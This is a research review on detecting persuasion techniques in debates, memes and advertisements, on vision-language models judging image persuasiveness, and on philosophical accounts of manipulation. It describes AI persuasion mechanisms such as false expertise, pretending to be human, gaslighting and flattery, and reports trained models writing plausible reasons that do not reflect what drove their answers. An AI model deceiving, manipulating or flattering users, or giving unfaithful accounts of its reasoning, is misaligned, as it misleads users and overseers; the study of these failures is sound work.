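*LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) describes the main system that relied on prompts alone. The system used two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, which were asked to reason step by step. The techniques were split into two groups, each with its own prompt, to avoid overloading the models with 25 definitions at once. This system had the best macro-averaged F1 in every language except Croatian. Fine-tuned models scored highest in Croatian, Russian and Slovene on micro-averaged F1, which gives more weight to common techniques.

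The prompted system also came last at detection in four languages. In Russian it scored 0.73, well below the score for always saying "yes", which suggests that it missed many paragraphs. One reason may be that it accepted a passage only if the model quoted it exactly and gave a confidence of at least 0.99.

This pattern makes sense because a fine-tuned model trains on hundreds of examples of common techniques, which show where annotators draw the line, but it may train on only a dozen examples of a rare one. A prompted model is given a definition of every technique, including the rare ones, but the definitions don't show how strictly the annotators applied them.

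*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* tested zero-shot and fine-tuned models on single sentences, but gave the zero-shot models an easier task. The five zero-shot models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among only six broad groups of techniques, such as attacks on reputation. Their macro-averaged F1 scores were 0.24 to 0.29 in Bulgarian and Polish and 0.20 to 0.23 in Russian. The fine-tuned models chose among all 25 techniques and scored 0.24 in Bulgarian, 0.23 in Polish and 0.07 in Russian.

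Fine-tuning produced nearly equal scores on a harder task, which suggests it was the better method for Bulgarian and Polish, where about 3,000 training sentences were available. Russian had only about 1,100, and the fine-tuned model scored zero on most techniques in that language. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same 25 labels.

GPT-4 did almost as well as a fine-tuned model on the simpler task of deciding whether an English meme uses any persuasion technique at all. Abaskohi and colleagues found that GPT-4, without training on the task, got a micro-averaged F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for their fine-tuned model, and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78.

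All the prompted models in these comparisons are several generations old, and most were small and cheap even when new. Current models would very likely do better zero-shot, though disagreement among annotators would still limit their scores.

### Easy and hard techniques

The next table gives F1 for individual techniques. The news figures are for ApplicaAI's winning system, which only had to name techniques in passages that people had marked. The other columns are for the fine-tuned models on the 2026 Slavic corpus. These models had to find techniques in whole sentences, which is harder and partly explains their lower scores.

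| Technique | English news, 2020 | Bulgarian debates | Polish debates | Russian posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Name calling | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Doubt | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Questioning the reputation | Not a label | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Repetition | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0 |
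| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Straw man | 0.25, merged with whataboutism and red herring | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Loaded language is the technique that models detect most reliably overall. It is the most common technique in the 2020 news articles and in the Slavic corpus, so models see many examples. It is also easier to detect because it is short, averaging two or three words in memes, and the evidence is usually in the words themselves. In the Slavic corpus, a classifier that looked only at sequences of three to five letters scored 0.60 on loaded language in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish when it was given the marked passage.

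A straw man, which distorts an opponent's view, is harder to detect because the reader has to know what the opponent said, which may be several speeches earlier. Recognizing causal oversimplification requires some knowledge of the other causes. Whataboutism averages 23 words in memes, and no particular word identifies it.

How well systems detect repetition depends heavily on how researchers set up the task. Repetition should be among the easiest techniques for a computer to detect, but a model that reads one sentence at a time can't match a phrase to the same phrase two paragraphs earlier. In 2020, some teams added rules that searched the rest of the article for the marked phrase. The top two systems scored above 0.5 on repetition, while many others scored around 0.2.

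Doubt and questioning the reputation fall between these extremes. The winning system in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* scored 0.56 on doubt and only 0.08 on the class that combined bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum, which contradicts the paper's claim that doubt is the hardest class. Piskorski and colleagues list doubt among the easier techniques, and put distractions and simplifications among the hardest.

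Still, neither label is reliable, perhaps partly because they overlap. The Slavic guidelines define doubt as questioning someone's competence or credibility, and questioning the reputation as attacking their moral character. Yet their example of the second is a Polish speaker who accuses two parties of governing for 20 years without preparing the country's defences, which sounds at least as much like a charge of incompetence. A person or a model trained on such examples will have trouble telling the labels apart.

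Some of the differences between languages are probably due to chance. The Polish model scored 0.61 on appeals to authority and the Bulgarian model scored zero, but the test sets had only 12 and 6 such sentences.

### From propaganda to advertising copy

The methods transfer to advertising more easily than the trained models do. Marking exact words would be useful for advertisements, because a reviewer could immediately check that a scarcity label is based on "Sunday only". Unlabelled text could also help where few examples are labelled, as it did for loan requests.

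Some of the labelled data may also transfer to advertising. When Nayak and Kosseim added 7,000 labelled news passages to their 7,000 memes, hierarchical F1 on the development set rose from 0.46 to 0.56. News and memes look very different, but they shared most of their labels. Advertising shares fewer of those labels, though appeals to authority, exaggeration and slogans occur in all three, and the bandwagon label is close to what advertising calls social proof.

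Models often do poorly on the shared labels. In the running-shoe advertisement, a propaganda detector would have a good chance of recognising "Only a fool runs in anything else" as name calling, but insults are uncommon in advertisements. "Two million runners can't be wrong" is far more typical. It is a bandwagon appeal, a technique that the best system of 2020 almost never identified correctly.

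A model can't learn from propaganda data to find selling tactics that the lists of techniques leave out, such as free gifts and price anchors. The closest label to a sales deadline is "appeal to time", which appears in the longer lists and covers claims that the moment has come to act. The Slavic-language models scored 0.33 on this label in Polish, which had eight examples, and zero in the other two languages.

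A detector can also mislabel a tactic that has no label of its own. Dimitrov and colleagues give "quality guaranteed" as an example of exaggeration, so a detector trained on their memes might report a guarantee as an overstatement, even if the shop does refund dissatisfied customers. The loaded language label would often be correct but would do little to distinguish between advertisements, because most of them use emotive words such as "irresistible" or "pure".

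A change of setting can hurt performance even when the labels stay the same. Piskorski and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Russian to systems failing to carry over what they had learned from parliamentary debates. A detector for advertising copy will therefore need labelled advertisements, to train it on the missing tactics and to check it on the familiar ones. The results for loan requests suggest that the first useful batch could be small, since 20 labelled requests and many unlabelled ones were enough for an F1 of 0.63.

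## Do current models understand why an image persuades?

A detector can label an advertisement correctly even if the picture doesn't support its message. For example, it could correctly label a fire safety poster of a laughing family "cheerful", though the picture might not give anyone a reason to test a smoke alarm. Judging whether an image supports its message is a different task, and researchers need images that people have rated to test models on it.

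### A dataset of rated images

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) released *PVP*, a dataset of 28,454 images paired with 596 messages. Each message is a behaviour, such as "Do not smoke" or "Do yoga every morning", so the images resemble public-service advertising more than product advertising. The images use nine strategies. Eight come from four appeals, each with a positive version that shows the benefit of the behaviour and a negative version that shows the downside of not adopting it. The ninth, bandwagon, has only one version.

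| Appeal | What the image shows | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persona | How other people would see the viewer | Positive and negative |
| Internal emotion | How the viewer would feel | Positive and negative |
| External emotion | How other people would feel | Positive and negative |
| Consequence | Any other result, such as wealth or harm | Positive and negative |
| Bandwagon | How many others already do it | One |

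For each strategy, GPT-4o wrote three reasons to adopt the behaviour. For example, one reason not to study all night was that it impairs memory. The researchers obtained two images for each reason, one from the image generator DALL-E and one from a Google search, for a total of 54 per message. They discarded about six per message on average, including images that did not convey the reason clearly and Google images that relied heavily on text.

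A survey company recruited 2,521 people in Korea to rate the images, with four people rating each image. Each person saw images for a single message and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each one motivated them to adopt the behaviour. Participants also completed questionnaires on their personality, values and moral outlook, and reported whether they already practised the behaviour.

The average rating was 4.65. Images that showed the viewer's own negative feelings were rated highest, at 5.83, and images that showed the viewer making a bad impression were rated lowest, at 3.73. The message made a larger difference than the strategy. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, while those for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. A low rating may therefore mean that the rater dislikes squats, even if the image is good.

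Kim and colleagues tested whether models could predict an individual's rating. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real ratings, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. LLaMA 3 8B, a small language model, reached 0.25 after training on the dataset, or 0.23 without the viewer's psychological profile. The small gain from the profile may not show that the model had learned how values affect persuasion, because the training data included the same people's ratings of other images, and a profile could have helped the model recognise a generous or strict rater.

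### Images that all four raters agreed on

Raters often disagree about the same image, so a model's wrong answer may only reflect a difference in taste. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, by Park and Kim, reduces this problem by keeping only the 384 image-message pairs that all four raters scored from 0 to 2 and the 178 that all four scored from 8 to 10. These 562 pairs are about 2% of the dataset.

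Park and Kim showed each pair to four vision-language models and asked whether the image was persuasive, yes or no. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Model | Persuasive images found (of 178) | Unpersuasive images called persuasive (of 384) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 176 | 169 | 51% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 173 | 219 | 44% | 60.1% |
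| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 158 | 183 | 46% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Alibaba) | 160 | 235 | 41% | 55.0% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | undefined | 68.3% |

GPT-5 was barely more accurate than a rule that rejects every image. It did use the pictures, since it found almost all the persuasive ones and rejected 56% of the others. But it also called 169 images persuasive that had motivated none of the four raters. It still called too many images persuasive when Park and Kim included less clear-cut cases, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 46% on 4,531 pairs.

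Some of these false alarms may be defensible. Each rater saw only one message, so a good picture of someone doing squats could be labeled unpersuasive because four raters did not want to do the exercise. A separate group of 141 people, recruited online, matched the original labels only about 78% of the time. GPT-5 matched them about 70% of the time, so it was about 8 points behind a new human judge, a much smaller gap than the 30 points between it and a perfect score.

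### Colour, layout and content

Park and Kim measured features of each image at three levels, which they call visual persuasive factors, to find out what people and models were responding to.

| Level | What they measured | How persuasive images differed, according to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Colourfulness, variety of colours, brightness, and whether the main colour suits the message | Slightly less colourful, with a main colour that more often suited the message |
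| Compositional | How much of the viewer's likely attention, and of the area relevant to the message, falls near the centre or near points a third of the way in from the edges | Slightly more attention near these points |
| Semantic | Whether the image contains a key object, a person or readable text | More key objects and less text |

A key object is something the message names, such as the knife in "Be careful when using a knife". Park and Kim report its effect as an odds ratio. For example, if 20% of images without a key object are persuasive, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying this by the human odds ratio of 3.36 gives 0.84, so about 46% of otherwise similar images with a key object would be persuasive.

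| Judge | Key object | Person | Text | Key object, among images that raters found unpersuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.36 | 1.25* | 0.60 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 2.87 | 1.56 | 0.94* | 2.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.68 | 1.58 | 1.35* | 2.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.03 | 1.88 | 1.37* | 1.41* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.73 | 2.48 | 1.47* | 1.99 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no effect.

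The models were right to favour images with key objects, and by this measure they relied on those objects no more than the human raters did. But all four models were also more likely to approve an image with a person in it, which made no reliable difference to the raters. Text in an image lowered the odds of a high human rating but not the odds of a model's approval. The result for text may not hold for real advertisements, because the raters were Korean, the text in the paper's examples is English, and image generators of that period often misspelled words.

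The last column covers false alarms. Among images that raters found unpersuasive, the odds of GPT-5 approving one were 2.18 times higher if it contained a key object. Park and Kim conclude that models mistake such cues for sufficient evidence. The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if a model weighed key objects sensibly and was too lenient overall.

Their experiments with different instructions are better evidence. In one, they told the models to treat people in an image as neutral unless they clearly helped the message. The share of unpersuasive images that the models approved fell by 9.4 percentage points on average, while recall fell by 4.4 points. In another, they gave the models a list of the key objects that matched the message, and F1 fell slightly for all four models. When Gemma was given this list and also told to reason step by step, its precision fell from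 46% to 37%. Confirming that the objects were there made the model more likely to approve images that people had rejected.

### The coffee machine

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, by Lee and colleagues, examines the reasons models give. One model was shown an image of a well-equipped kitchen with the message "Make coffee at home". It called the image persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, but the raters had found the image unpersuasive. Lee and colleagues call this mistake the message-relevance shortcut, in which a model judges an image persuasive just because it contains something related to the message.

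A better answer would explain how the machine might make someone want to brew coffee and consider what might make the image less persuasive. In a worked example, the researchers criticize a reason of this kind for ignoring the long receipts and luxury styling, which make the scene look expensive. The raters gave scores without explanations, so this criticism rests on the researchers' own reading of the picture.

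To measure how common the shortcut was, they used GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, to check the reasons four small models gave for answering "yes". Its assessments matched human ones 90% of the time.

| Model | Shortcut in all "yes" answers | Shortcut in wrong "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 74% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 16% |
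| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2% | 1% | 10% |

The shortcut could account for most of Phi's false alarms, but not for most of the other models'. Gemma hardly ever used it but still approved far too many images. Qwen used it no more often in wrong approvals than in approvals overall. The coffee machine illustrates one failure, but other causes must also have led these models to approve too many images.

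### Training on written reasons

Lee and colleagues then tried to teach the models to reason better, using only the AI-generated half of the dataset. They counted a score in a rater's top quarter as a vote for the image and one in the bottom quarter as a vote against. Because each rater saw only one message, comparing scores within each rater removes much of the effect of unpopular messages such as "Do squats". They kept images on which at least 75% of the votes agreed, which left about 823 for training and 206 for testing, with different messages in each set.

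Larger models received the correct label for each training image and wrote reasoning about the image. Their instructions varied in whether they required evidence on both sides or only one, and in whether they covered the whole scene or particular details. The small models learned to write similar reasoning before giving an answer.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive images and its accuracy on unpersuasive ones. A model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

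| Model | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, reason first | Trained on labels only | Trained on reasons and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% | 56.9% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.1% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 72.5% |

Three of the four untrained models became less accurate when asked to give a reason first. Training on reasons raised scores by 10 to 22 points, but training on the labels alone produced most of that gain. Adding the written reasons made a statistically significant improvement only for Phi and Gemma. With 206 test images, the margin of error on a single run is about 6 points either way, but the scores are averages of five runs with different splits.

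Training also made the models less lenient. Qwen's precision rose from 60% to 76%, while its recall fell from 81% to 75%. A fairly small set of labelled examples may be enough to teach a model the threshold people use, even if it learns little about their reasons for it.

### Do the reasons explain the answers?

A reason is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Nobody can read this directly from the text, so Lee and colleagues used three partial tests:

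- **Groundedness:** does the reason describe what is in the image? GPT-6 Astra judged this.
- **Consistency:** does the reason support the answer the model gave? GPT-5 judged this.
- **Sensitivity:** does the model become less confident in its answer when the evidence it cited is weakened?

For the sensitivity test, GPT-5 turned each reason into an editing instruction, and an image editor changed the picture. If a model had approved an image because of a colourful figure on an exercise ball, the editor might replace the figure with an ordinary person. The researchers then calculated

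Δ = log *P*(*ŷ* | *I*, *m*) − log *P*(*ŷ* | *I*′, *m*)

where *ŷ* is the model's original answer, *m* is the message, and *I* and *I*′ are the original and edited images. The reason passes if Δ is above zero. The table gives the average share of reasons that passed each test across the four models.

| Method | Groundedness | Consistency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reason first | 61.5% | 90.3% | 75.1% |
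| Rewarded for correct answers | 67.6% | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| Trained on reasons and labels | 79.3% | 99.1% | 65.7% |

After training on written reasons, the models described the images more accurately and contradicted themselves less. But for every model except Gemma, the answer then depended less on the evidence the model cited. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training reasons mentioned minor details as well as decisive ones, so the models learned to cite both. The training also rewarded the models for writing a reason that fitted the label, whether or not the answer depended on it.

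Training that rewarded only correct answers did even less to encourage models to write faithful reasons. One model trained this way described a first-aid kit as a "gift box" but still judged the image correctly. Another answer gave reasons why a picture of a fire hazard was persuasive, then ended with the correct verdict, "no".

The sensitivity score of 65.7% is modest, because edits unrelated to the reason also lowered confidence about half the time. But people judged that only 75% of the targeted edits changed the image's persuasiveness in the intended direction, so some reasons may have failed because of a poor edit.

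After training, models gave a reason that was both grounded and consistent for 74% to 81% of their wrong answers and 72% to 83% of their correct ones. This is the most worrying result for anyone reviewing a model's work, because trusting answers that have accurate and coherent explanations would give almost no protection against errors.

### Would newer models do better?

The models that Lee and colleagues trained are small, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Park and Kim also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its accuracy. But its accuracy fell from 70% to 65% when they gave it more reasoning effort and a structured set of questions about key objects. They also tested two versions of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The version built for extended reasoning had higher recall than the standard one (97% against 87%) but lower precision (45% against 50%).

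Later models have been tested mainly on related tasks. With improved instructions, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 80% when judging whether reasons matched their images, compared with 57% for GPT-5 with the original instructions. This is good evidence of progress in checking descriptions, but judging persuasion requires more than an accurate description. *A³* (2026), which covers the aesthetics of advertisements, notes that models without specialised training tend to describe an image when asked to judge it.

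*Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, judge whether a human's or a model's critique of a photograph would be more useful to the photographer. All four agreed on only half of the pairs of critiques. When the researchers shortened the models' critiques, the three newer judges chose them 6 to 12 percentage points less often. This could be because the shorter critiques were less useful or because the judges favour longer text.

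Even a model that matched the PVP ratings perfectly would only be predicting opinions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may call an image motivating and then do nothing. Both follow-up studies also removed most of the images on which raters disagreed, but raters will often disagree about an advertiser's pictures.

### From persuasive images to persuasion tactics

A tactic detector only has to label the attempt to persuade, but it can still mislabel an object as a tactic. A crowd in an advertisement for running shoes may be social proof, but at a music festival it may be part of what the customer is buying. Similarly, a dentist can lend authority to a toothpaste, but in an advertisement for a dental practice may just be the person offering the appointment.

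False alarms become a bigger problem when the tactic being detected is rare. Suppose a consumer agency screens 10,000 advertisements, 500 of which use a false deadline, with a detector that has the same error rates as GPT-5 had on the 562 clear cases. It would find about 494 of the 500, but it would also flag about 4,180 of the other 9,500. Only about one in ten flagged advertisements would contain a false deadline, whereas 51% of the images GPT-5 flagged were persuasive when nearly a third of all the images were.

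## When does a persuasion tactic amount to manipulation?

Even a detector that found every scarcity appeal without a single false alarm could not pick out the manipulative ones. Suppose a hotel-booking site displays the line "Only two rooms left at this price". The scarcity label is correct in all three of these cases:

- Two rooms are left, and every visitor sees the line.
- Forty rooms are left, and the site invented the number.
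- Two rooms are left, but the site shows the line only to visitors whose browsing history suggests that they buy on impulse.

Most people would object to the invented number, and many would object to the targeting. But the words are identical, so a detector that reads only the message must give the same answer in every case. If 1,000 hotel pages carry the line and it is false on 300 of them, labelling every claim true misses the 300 false ones, while labelling every claim false wrongly flags the other 700. More training data would not help, because the true and false claims are worded the same way.

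Knowing the facts behind the message would not settle every case either, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Four accounts of manipulation

One influential view, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), is that manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A weakness may be common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first one seen, or personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. The influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

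One of their examples is a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. Doing so would fit the definition well, since the teenagers would not know why they were seeing the advertisement at that moment.

The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt someone have usually tried to hide their influence and failed. That reply does not fit this case well, because the advertisers' profit motive was never a secret.

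Klenk also points out that, on the hidden-influence view, a tactic stops being manipulation once the target notices it. This could shift responsibility from advertisers to the public, who would be expected to learn to spot the tricks.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that an influencer acts manipulatively when they try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer considers ideal for that person. Beliefs can fall short of the ideal by being false or by distracting from what matters. Desires can conflict with the person's own view of what there is most reason to do, and emotions can be unwarranted or make something seem more important than it is.

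Noggle gives the example of a car commercial that contains no outright lies but tries to create the impression that the car will make its owner young, vigorous and sexy. He counts this as manipulation because the advertiser knows the impression is false. In his view, an advertiser who sincerely believed the message would not be manipulating anyone. Some readers find this hard to accept, but Noggle stands by it, comparing the sincere advertiser to someone who preaches that the earth is flat and is not lying because he believes it. He adds that the advertisement might still be wrong for other reasons.

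Nagging and peer pressure are also difficult for this account, because they can work without creating a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. Noggle responds in a 2025 book that such pressure leads people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes his argument but leaves open whether it will convince other philosophers.

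AI creates a more serious problem for any account based on intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) discusses software that shows visitors different versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that works best. That version may contain a trick that nobody chose or even noticed.

Klenk's own account covers such cases. On this view, people act manipulatively if they use a method to make others do, think or feel something and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons for it. For software, Klenk replaces the person's aim with the function of the method. If a booking site keeps the line about two rooms only because it raises sales, the line is manipulative even if it is true.

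This account risks covering too much. A commercial with a puppy would count as manipulative if its makers chose the puppy only because puppies increase sales. Klenk accepts that parents often influence young children in this way, and that it is often permissible. He also acknowledges that all generative AI might count as manipulative, which would make the term useless for separating good systems from bad ones.

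As a possible test, Klenk suggests comparing a system's message with the one it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. For the hotel, the second message might be "Two rooms left on this site. Similar hotels nearby have space." A large gap would suggest indifference to the visitor's reasons. But someone would first have to write the ideal message, and people would disagree about what belongs in it.

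El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, start with the output of the AI system. They call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
2. It exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information.
3. It is likely to weaken people's ability to make their own decisions well.

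This definition does not require intention or secrecy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, also rank the mechanisms of AI persuasion by their risk of harm:

| Risk | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, pretending to be human |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting (making people doubt their sense of reality), fearmongering, threats |
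| Intermediate | Humanlike behaviour | Simulated feelings |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, agreeing with everything the user believes |
| Intermediate | Changes to how choices are presented | Anchoring, selective information |
| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to the user's preferences or personality |

Personalisation shows why it matters how a mechanism is used. A travel assistant might recommend a train to one person because it is fast and to another because it has a smaller carbon footprint, giving each a reason that matters to them. An assistant could also use the same ability to direct frightening claims at someone prone to anxiety.

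The strongest objection is Klenk's argument that using people's mental shortcuts need not be manipulative, because these shortcuts are often reasonable. For example, people rely on testimony from credible sources without working through the evidence, and would learn very little if they didn't. El-Sayed and colleagues can reply that an output must also weaken the person's decision-making to count as manipulative. But then the classification depends mostly on this third condition, and the name of the mechanism does not show whether an output meets it.

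Their ranking has the same weakness. The higher-risk group includes "social conformity pressure", which covers statements about what most other people do. "Two million runners can't be wrong" would therefore rank as riskier than "Was $120, now $84", even if the first were true and the second false. The 2026 list that separates acceptable techniques from coercive ones counts social proof as acceptable.

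### The hotel message under each account

The four accounts give these verdicts on the three versions of the hotel message:

| Version | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, shown to everyone | Probably not, if visitors can see what the line is for | Not if the site thinks the shortage deserves the attention it gets | Yes, if the site chose the line only because it sells rooms | Probably not, because it gives a relevant fact |
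| False | Yes, unless the visitor sees through it | Yes, if the site knows it is false | Yes, if the site does not care whether it gives visitors real reasons | Yes, if it is likely to weaken the decision, even if the error was accidental |
| True, aimed at impulsive visitors | Yes, if the visitor is unaware of the targeting | Yes, if the site hopes visitors will act against their better judgement | Yes, if the site targets them only because it works | Yes, if it exploits their impulsiveness and weakens the decision |

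Nearly every verdict has a condition attached, and the message does not show whether any of these conditions is met. To decide, a detector would need several further kinds of evidence:

- the number of rooms available when the line appeared, and whether the price rose once they had gone
- the rules that determined who saw the line, and what the site knew about those people
- the reason the site chose it, as shown by design documents, test results or the goal it set for its software
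- what visitors knew about the targeting, or could easily have found out
- how visitors who saw the line behaved, compared with similar visitors who did not

Noggle thought that strangers could seldom tell whether someone had acted manipulatively, because they would need to know how that person saw the situation, what response the person considered appropriate, and what effect the person expected to have. Companies may be easier to investigate than individuals. For example, a booking site that optimises its pages automatically has to specify what counts as success, and it may keep records of every version it tried.

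The conditions also suggest that a yes-or-no label may be the wrong format. In another 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases resemble clear examples to varying degrees through shared features such as secrecy and the use of psychological weaknesses. A detector built on this idea would report which features it found and leave the overall judgement to a person.

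### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways persuasion can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and choose, and it comes from the manipulative elements of persuasion. Outcome harm is any harm that results from being persuaded, and even sound arguments can lead to it. For example, good reasons might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to.

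A bad outcome and interference with a person's decision are separate harms, and either can occur without the other. A guest who relies on a booking site's accurate count of remaining rooms and then finds that her room is damp suffers only a bad outcome. A false count might hurry another guest into booking a room she would have chosen anyway. She loses no money, but the site has still interfered with her decision.

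Manipulation can help its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. His action may be justified, but it would have been better to support her without manipulation. Many philosophers explain such cases by saying that manipulation always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it.

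El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Encouraging people to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. This is a good practical reason to study the process, since a developer can examine an AI system's messages before knowing how they will affect each user.

But claims of process harm also need evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than infer it from the definition of manipulation. If this is right, proof that the hotel invented its room count would show that it tried to interfere with guests' decisions, but not how far it succeeded.

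### Are some tactics manipulative by definition?

Some labels, such as false promise or invented deadline, describe tactics that are deceptive whoever receives them. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that deception always gets around a person's rational decision-making, and the other three accounts also count deliberate deception as manipulation, at least when it succeeds. A correct label would be enough to classify these tactics as manipulation, without first settling the wider dispute.

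The label is hard to apply correctly because an annotator who sees only a promise can't tell whether it is deceptive. "We will refund you within 30 days" is a false promise only if the company has no intention of paying. El-Sayed and colleagues make a similar point about promised rewards, which they call deceptive only if the reward never comes.

Most tactics are neutral in themselves, even when the facts are known. Noggle argues against any list of inherently manipulative influences, because the same method can lead people towards good judgement or away from it. A vivid description of starving children may help listeners give the suffering its proper weight. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, also appeals to emotion, but he does it to make Othello jealous without cause. Klenk gives the example of the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip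 or a fair reminder.

Sometimes, though, a detector can obtain the missing fact. If a sale that "ends Sunday" returns every Monday, a system that compares the shop's pages over several weeks can show that the deadline is false. A chatbot's claim to be human is always false, so a reviewer who knows that the speaker is software can label it as deceptive from the words alone. Labels are therefore enough to identify manipulation for a small group of tactics, provided the detector has access to more than a single message, but not for cheerfulness, concreteness or social proof, which account for far more of the labels in advertising.

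### Labelling manipulation directly

Some researchers have asked annotators directly whether a conversation is manipulative, rather than starting from the tactic. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues between two characters. It defines mental manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's "psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit". Annotators could also choose from 11 techniques and five vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses the manipulator targets in the victim.

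The definition is very broad. Job applicants who describe their strengths use language to influence an employer's perception for their own benefit, but few people would call that manipulation. The definition also leaves out manipulation for the target's own good, such as lying to a friend to get him to see a doctor. Annotators must therefore have relied partly on their own sense of what counts as manipulation.

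Three students from a group of 17 judged each dialogue. Their agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. This is close to the 0.55 for tactics in advertisements, though the tasks are very different. All three students gave the same answer for 2,915 dialogues, or 73%, so an average pair agreed about 82% of the time, compared with roughly 55% expected by chance.

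Annotators found it harder to say how the manipulation worked. By majority vote, they judged about 70% of the dialogues manipulative. At least two annotators agreed on a technique in about three-quarters of these, but on a vulnerability in only about a quarter. This is a problem for applying Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which includes exploiting a vulnerability.

The share of manipulative dialogues is high because of how the researchers chose them. They searched a much larger collection of film scripts for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me", and used a trained classifier to find more. A system that labeled every dialogue in the finished corpus manipulative would be right 70% of the time, with an F1 of 0.83.

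To train the classifier, the researchers first asked GPT-4 Turbo to find manipulative dialogues in the film scripts. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34%. Later models may well do better, but GPT-4 Turbo's two false alarms for every correct detection suggest that it was responding to signs of conflict or pressure that are common in ordinary arguments.

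Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on seven existing datasets about toxic language and mental health, but the models did not get better at detecting manipulation. Emotion was not a reliable guide either, because joy and anger were the two most common emotions in both manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues.

Later corpora have moved away from film scripts, where writers often exaggerate manipulation for an audience. *SELF-PERCEPT (2025)* introduces MultiManip, a set of reality-show conversations among several people, each of which can have more than one manipulation label. Half of the conversations are manipulative, so a model gains no advantage by always answering "manipulative".

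*Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation (2025)* introduces ReaMent, a set of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including interviews and group discussions. A stricter subset contains only the dialogues on which all annotators agreed. The paper compares ReaMent with LegalCon, an earlier set of 1,038 courtroom conversations.

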